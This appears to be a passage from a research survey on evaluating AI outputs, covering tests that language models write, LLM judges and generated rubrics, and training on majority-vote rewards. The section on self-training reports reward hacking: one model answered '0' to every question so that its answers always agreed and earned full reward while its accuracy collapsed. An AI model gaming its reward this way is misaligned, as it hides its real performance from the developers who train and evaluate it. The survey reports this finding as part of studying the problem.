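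Coverage shows which code ran, but not whether any test checked the result. It also can't reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. For example, a program that only calls round() has one statement and no branches, so a single test with the input 2.3 gives full coverage.

Mutation score is more demanding, because a test must fail when the program is changed. But the existing program is assumed to be correct. Suppose the suite for the round() program contains the faulty test 2.5 → 2, and a planted change makes the program round halves up. The test fails, so the change counts as a detected fault, even though it fixed the program.

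Earlier studies, mostly of human-written tests, found that much of the link between coverage or mutation scores and a suite's effectiveness disappeared when researchers compared suites of equal size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated this work with tests written by eleven models. They used 318 Java methods from real projects, each in a buggy version and a fixed version. The models wrote separate suites from each version, more than 100,000 tests in all. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

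When the models worked from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs. The correlation with bug detection was 0.86 for both branch coverage and mutation score, and 0.62 for statement coverage. Holding the number of tests at ten barely changed the correlation for branch coverage. These correlations come from only 13 data points, which include two models run both with and without reasoning.

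Within a single model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was usually below 0.2, and mutation score was also a weak predictor. So these measures can help a developer choose a model, but they do little to predict which of that model's suites will catch a bug.

When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was a weak predictor in every comparison. Running more of the code doesn't help if the tests copy its buggy behaviour. Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores in this setting because mutation testing requires tests that the program passes, which would exclude the tests that expose its bug.

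They also found little connection between the number of tests in a suite and the bugs it detected. Adding a test to a suite can still help, and it never makes the suite catch fewer bugs. The researchers suggest that models write more tests for methods that need more of them, so the longer suites may have been written for methods that are harder to test.

### Reaching an error without noticing it

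Hamidi and colleagues studied whether suites with high coverage or mutation scores can catch errors in programs written by models. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs, half of them from task descriptions with deliberate defects such as missing information. Of these, 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded faults that at least a quarter of their tests exposed, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, which left 6,066.

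For each faulty program, the study drew tests at random from a generated pool and kept those that increased coverage or mutation score, until the suite matched the whole pool on that measure. It then measured whether the tests triggered the fault and whether they detected it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's. It detects the fault only if its expected result also exposes the difference.

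| Measure used to choose tests | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

The suites detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults, whichever measure the researchers used. At a detection rate of 2%, a pass would multiply the odds that a program is correct by only 1.02, even if correct programs always passed. Choosing tests by these measures was little better than choosing the same number at random.

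The rates are low partly because the researchers removed 59% of the faults as too easy and then kept only the hardest of the rest. The difference between triggering and detection is more informative. In about a third of cases the suite contained an input that triggered the error, but the expected result usually failed to flag it, which more inputs can't fix.

The researchers then gave models the task description and the triggering inputs but hid the faulty program. The detection rate rose by an average of between six and seven percentage points for suites chosen by mutation score but didn't change for suites chosen by coverage. The paper's explanation for the lack of change, that only the expected results changed, can't be right because detection depends on those results. The gain is therefore hard to interpret, although it fits other evidence that seeing a wrong program leads models to write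 wrong tests.

### Comparisons with human-written suites

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written tests with 4,000 suites written by ten model configurations. Each configuration used four prompts to write suites for 100 Python classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it). Median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, so coverage could not be used to rank them.

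Mutation score correlated only weakly with line coverage (0.11) and negatively with the number of test functions (−0.31), though again the larger suites may have belonged to harder classes. The comparison is cleaner for the 52 classes on which Claude Opus 4.6's suites ran both with and without extended thinking. With thinking, the model wrote 32 test functions per class instead of 56, and the mutation score fell only from 94.3% to 93.2%.

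The human suites caught an average of 88.3% of the planted faults, and the suites the models wrote from the researchers' own prompt caught 90.2% to 96.2%. But these averages cover different classes because many suites didn't run to completion. The human figure comes from 82 classes and the 96.2% from only seven, so the comparison doesn't show which tests were better.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests on 29 real bugs from Python projects. Tests written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of the bugs, while the projects' human-written tests caught five. Line coverage was similar across all 52 tasks in the study, which included some without historical bugs, at 88.5% for the model's tests and 84.8% for the human ones.

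This comparison is also unequal, because the model could see the change that fixed each bug, while people wrote their tests before the bug or without reference to it. The study therefore supports asking a model to write a test when a developer fixes a bug, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. It doesn't show that models are better at finding unknown bugs.

Vathana and colleagues report 69% detection and Hamidi and colleagues only 1% to 2%, partly because the model in the first study saw the correction, while the models in the second saw the faulty program and were tested on faults chosen for their difficulty.

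The correlations of 0.86 and 0.11 are also compatible. The higher figure comes from comparing the average results of different models, and the lower one from comparing individual suites, where Zhao and colleagues also found weak relationships. Nearly all the suites that Al-Ahmad and colleagues examined had full line coverage, which left little variation from which to measure a correlation. One study also counted real bugs, while the other counted planted faults.

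A suite can't catch an error in code it never runs, so it's still worth writing more tests when coverage is low, though reaching high coverage is a poor reason to stop.

### Building tests from human mistakes

SAGA improves on random inputs by using solutions that people submitted to the contest sites. It works in four steps:

1. A model studies ten correct solutions to a problem and identifies the limits and special cases that they handle.
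2. The model compares a person's correct solution with the same person's last wrong submission before it, and looks for inputs on which the two differ.
3. The model writes short programs that generate such inputs, with code to check that the inputs obey the problem's rules.
4. A known correct solution computes the expected results.

In the rounding example, comparing a correct program with each wrong one would give the input 2.5 for the program that uses round(), 2.7 for the one that drops the fraction, and −14.5 for the one that rounds halves away from zero. Tests with these inputs reject all three wrong programs. A small suite can therefore be complete for a known list of mistakes, even though no finite suite is complete for every possible mistake.

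Correct and wrong human solutions both helped. On the 270 newer problems, SAGA's verifier accuracy was 26.05% when it only analyzed correct solutions, 26.67% when it only compared wrong submissions with their corrected versions, and 32.58% when it did both. In another trial, on Codeforces problems, Ma and colleagues removed the comparison with wrong submissions and doubled the number of correct solutions. Verifier accuracy fell from 47.08% to 38.73%, so the extra correct solutions didn't make up for losing the information in the wrong ones.

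The wrong submissions that guide SAGA seem to come from the same collection that the researchers use to score it, so part of its success may come from catching mistakes it was already given. Most of the improvement is probably real, because the version that analyses only correct solutions largely avoids this problem and still keeps 73% of SAGA's gain over random inputs in detection rate and 59% of the gain in verifier accuracy.

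Tests based on human solutions also caught more mistakes by models. On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, models' average scores were 9.56% lower in relative terms with SAGA's tests than with LiveCodeBench's, and two models swapped places in the ranking. Most of the extra rejections were probably correct because the expected results came from a known correct solution, although the tests could still reject correct answers to problems with several valid answers.

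Developers without a collection of human mistakes can ask for tests that would catch planted ones. Al-Ahmad and colleagues designed a prompt that asks for tests that fail if someone changes an operator, a constant or a condition. Among suites that ran to completion, it gave the highest mutation score of four prompts for seven of the ten model configurations, usually by a few points or less. But its suites ran to completion on only 48.8% of classes, compared with 57.1% for the shortest prompt.

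Developers who build tests from known mistakes should set some wrong programs aside and use only those to measure how well the tests detect errors. If one of these programs passes, developers can add an input that exposes it, but they can no longer use that program to measure how complete the suite is.

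## Does raising agreement make judgements more accurate?

Judges' verdicts are often more accurate when the judges agree than when they split, but that doesn't mean raising agreement will make verdicts more accurate. Researchers have raised agreement by rewriting rubrics, dropping disputed items and training models to match their own most common answer, and then checked whether accuracy also rose.

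### How models write and apply rubrics

A model that writes a rubric usually sees only the user's request and some instructions. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) give the model a medical conversation and ask it to act as a physician who lists what a good reply should do and avoid. Each item is worth a number of points, negative for harmful behaviour. The score is the sum of the points for the items the judge marks as met, divided by the total positive points available. If the items are worth 5, 3, 2 and −4, a reply that meets the first two but also does the harmful thing scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 40%.

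The study's model, Qwen3-14B, wrote rubrics that matched physicians' rubrics poorly when it had only the instructions. Its rubrics improved when it also had human rubrics for similar questions.

A judge's verdict may depend on how a rubric item is worded as well as on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a statistical model that saw only the rubric text predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. This doesn't prove that the judges are biased, since nearly every answer meets an item like "uses clear language". But judges can agree on such an item without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

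### Generated rubrics against expert ones

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had labelled the better one. Annotators wrote a rubric for each task, a short list of yes-or-no items, without seeing the answers. Seven models judged the pairs with no rubric, with their own rubrics and with the human-written ones. The table shows how often four of the models chose the better answer.

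| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, gives the average gain from human rubrics as 27%. The average over the seven models is actually about 26 percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. That also explains how some judges did worse than guessing.

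Generating more rubrics didn't close the accuracy gap with the human rubric. Accuracy for GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% with four generated rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and for Gemini 3 Flash it stayed near 57%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two items from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight.

Combining 32 generated rubrics didn't help, though it should have if their mistakes were unrelated. One example suggests why. A user asked for Java code that converts database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this isn't realistic. The generated rubric was based on the assumption that it is, and required particular software libraries, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. More rubrics based on the same assumption would favour the same answer.

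Chen, Han and colleagues also describe GER-Eval, a 2026 study by Siro and colleagues, which found that generated rubrics were consistent within a model but differed considerably between models. If a developer asks one model for ten rubrics, much of their agreement may therefore come from how that model tends to write rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues also cite an experiment in which simple generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs, from 55.6% to 42.9%. Generated rubrics helped a little on RubricBench, so using one can be better or worse than using none.

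### Agreement between clinicians and a model

Generated rubrics did better in a study of medical notes. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examined Hyperscribe, a program that turns recorded consultations into updates to patient charts. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 each wrote a rubric. A scoring model applied the rubrics to ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe.

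The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means 71% of pairs are in the same order.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median tau, two clinicians | Median tau, clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
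| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the last three versions, o3's rubrics, which cost about $0.02 each compared with $29.50 for a clinician's, agreed with a clinician's rubrics at least as well as another clinician's did. But this was mostly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other less than before. The median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and notes that are nearly all good are harder to rank. Shah and colleagues call this "ceiling compression".

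They also credit improvement in the model's rubrics, since agreement between clinicians and o3 rose slightly. However, o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so only the notes changed between versions. Agreement can evidently rise or fall because the work being checked has changed, even when the checks stay the same.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasising different clinical matters. They tested the clinicians' rubrics directly by having each clinician pick the best and worst of several notes. A rubric counted as valid only if the scoring model consistently rated the best note above the worst. Just over half of the clinicians' rubrics passed, so a rubric wasn't necessarily usable just because an expert wrote it. The o3 rubrics didn't have to pass this test. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

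### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree because a rubric is unclear, clearer wording might bring them closer both to each other and to people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. They used three datasets that already had human ratings:

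- SummEval has news summaries that experts rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The study used 400 of them.
- HealthBench has replies to medical conversations, with physicians' verdicts on whether each reply meets a criterion. The study used 1,000 items.
- USR Topical-Chat has conversational replies that annotators rated for six qualities. The study used 360 of them.

The procedure never used the human ratings to choose or edit clauses:

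1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for SummEval and USR into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were.
2. All five judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material and explained their verdicts.
3. Han and Kim selected the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to five for each quality and never more than half of its clauses.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, using the disputed cases and the judges' explanations. It added examples if there were cases that all five judges passed and cases that all five failed.
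5. The judges scored the remaining four-fifths of the material with the edited rubric.

Rewriting any clause might increase agreement, especially if the rewrite adds examples. As a control, the same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite clauses chosen at random from those not selected. Each version of the rubrics had 23 rewritten clauses. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation began.

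They measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On a five-point scale, scores of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5.

The table gives the effects of rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first and last numeric columns compare the edited rubric with the original, and the middle column compares it with the control.

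| Dataset | Change in alpha | Change in alpha relative to control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 [0.046, 0.092] | +0.074 [0.047, 0.097] | −0.007 [−0.037, 0.021] |
| HealthBench | −0.012 [−0.031, 0.007] | +0.003 [−0.017, 0.023] | −0.023 [−0.043, −0.003] |
| USR | +0.027 [0.007, 0.047] | +0.007 [−0.009, 0.023] | +0.005 [−0.011, 0.023] |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, which removed about a sixth of the disagreement. The control shows that the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, didn't detectably change.

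The other two datasets showed no clear effect. On USR, alpha rose by less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had required in advance, and the rise wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for nine comparisons. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench wasn't significant either. The editor rewrote only five HealthBench criteria, which covered 15% of the scored items, so even a useful edit could have had little effect on the total.

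The interval for the SummEval result allows for a small gain or loss in accuracy from rewriting. The comparison with the original rubric also combines two changes, splitting the rubric into clauses and rewriting the disputed ones. Splitting lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480, and rewriting brought it back up to 0.494, so the rewriting may have helped slightly. But rewriting the control clauses gave a tau of 0.516 while barely changing alpha. The edits that raised agreement most therefore seem to have helped accuracy less than the control edits did, although the interval for the difference in tau, −0.043 to 0.000, just includes zero.

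Another concern is that an Anthropic model edited rubrics for a panel with three Anthropic judges. But average agreement on SummEval also rose among the three small judges from different companies, from a kappa of 0.578 to 0.654.

Han and Kim attribute this to the editor lacking information about which reading the human raters had in mind. Suppose a rubric specifies only "rounds correctly", and judges disagree about whether 2.5 should become 2 or 3. The editor could end the dispute by changing the rubric to "rounds halves to the nearest even number". The judges would then all accept 2, but they would be wrong if the user wanted 3. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

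### Dropping the items that judges dispute

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal differently. They discard disputed rubric items and leave the rest unchanged. For each item, they count the cases on which all judges agree and calculate

(1 + cases with full agreement) / (2 + all cases).

At the strictest setting they tested, an item stays only if this score is at least 0.8. Unlike a rule requiring unanimity on every case, this threshold allows for occasional errors by the judges. If three judges are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they all agree on about 86% of cases. A sound item applied to 15 systems would then have only a 10% chance of getting full agreement on all 15.

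On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the filter raised agreement between the judges' majority and the human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, without using those labels to select items. Kappa also rose on two sets of financial tasks, from 0.851 to 0.971 and from 0.883 to 0.973, but there the verdicts were compared with another language model's, so those results don't show that they moved closer to people's.

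Dropping an item and rewriting it have different effects, which is why this seems to conflict with Han and Kim's result. Suppose a rubric has 100 items. The judges all agree on 60, and their verdict matches the human label on 90% of those. They split on the other 40, where the majority verdict matches the human label 60% of the time. The table also assumes that an editor who rewrites the disputed items picks the human raters' reading 60% of the time, and that all the judges then follow the editor's reading.

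| Rubric | Items scored | Unanimous items | Verdicts that match people | Unanimous verdicts that match people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 60 | 78% | 90% |
| Disputed items dropped | 60 | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Disputed items rewritten | 100 | 100 | 78% | 78% |

Dropping the disputed items raises accuracy without changing any verdicts, because the doubtful ones are no longer counted. Rewriting the disputed items produces complete agreement but leaves accuracy at 78%. It also makes agreement less useful as evidence, because readers can no longer tell the 60 reliable items from the 40 doubtful ones.

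Dropping items makes the rubric less complete. The filter kept only 286 of 624 items in one financial set and 81 of 195 in the other. The discarded items may concern the difficult judgements that matter most to an expert. Filtering also can't add requirements that were missing from the original rubric.

The improvement on JudgmentBench needs confirmation, because Chen, Sun and colleagues give no interval for it. The correlation there between an item's score and its agreement with the human labels was also weak, at 0.127. Filtering can't fully remove a bias that the judges share. The models' verdicts on JudgmentBench were positive 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human labels.

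### Improving an answer by a generated rubric

A rubric can also be used to improve answers. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model edit each one as little as possible to pass every item of a generated rubric. They then scored the edited answers with the physicians' rubrics.

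With rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the net gain in expert items passed was 11% of the items the original answers had failed. With rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not clearly above zero. An answer could therefore score perfectly on a generated rubric but hardly improve by the experts' standard.

By contrast, when the model edited answers to fail every generated item, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert items they had previously passed. Generated rubrics may therefore help detect when answers have become worse, even if the rubrics are poor targets for improving them.

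Part of this difference may come from the editing itself, since one serious flaw can make an answer fail many items, while a small repair may fix only one. The researchers found a similar pattern when they switched the rubrics' roles, editing answers to pass or fail the experts' rubrics and scoring them with the generated ones. Whatever the cause, training a model to satisfy these rubrics could produce high scores with little real improvement.

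### Training a model on its own majority answer

Some researchers use agreement directly as the reward in training, so they don't need to know the correct answers. In the basic method, described in *TTRL* (2025), a model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every answer that matches it.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains why raising agreement might improve accuracy. The majority vote among a model's answers is often more accurate than a single answer, so a model that learns to match the vote should improve. It can then learn from a new vote, as long as the vote remains more accurate than a single answer.

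A simple calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose that on six of ten questions, a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. On the other four, these figures are reversed. If training affects each question separately and continues until the model always gives its most common answer, the results are:

| | Before training | After training |
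|---|---|---|
| Single answers that are correct | 48% | 60% |
| Questions on which a large majority vote is correct | 60% | 60% |
| Average share of answers that match the most common one | 60% | 100% |

The model gains 12 percentage points but becomes no better than its original majority vote. On the four questions where the vote is wrong, its accuracy falls from 30% to zero, and sampling more answers no longer produces the correct one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result. Under its assumptions, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. The effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of questions for which the majority is right at the start. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in about half of the sets of answers to difficult science questions.

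Training a model on one question also changes its answers to others, so its accuracy can be higher or lower than the table predicts. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B first on relevant tasks from an existing collection, then on the model's own majority answers to the target questions. This combination gave the best results on all the paper's mathematics benchmarks. The first stage may have helped by making the majority right more often.

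Other attempts started well but then failed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), long training on majority answers remained stable only when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, trained on mathematics problems. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions, its reward rose sharply and then its accuracy fell.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training briefly improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but accuracy then collapsed to near zero even though the reward had quickly reached its maximum. In one case, the model's reasoning steps were correct, but it gave "0" as its final answer. If a model answers "0" to every question, its answers always agree, so it receives the same full reward as a model that answers every question correctly.

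Collapse can also happen without such an obvious trick. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns a reward, becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. Its method verifies answers with a software tool, so popularity alone doesn't decide the label. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead monitors how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes. Neither measurement requires knowing the correct answer, but a stable, dominant answer can still be wrong.

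Researchers haven't settled when training without known answers works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists other possible sources of the reported gains, such as benchmark questions already in a model's training data. Even a real rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the majority answers were right. To detect a collapse, developers need some questions with known answers, because the reward can stay at its maximum after accuracy has fallen.
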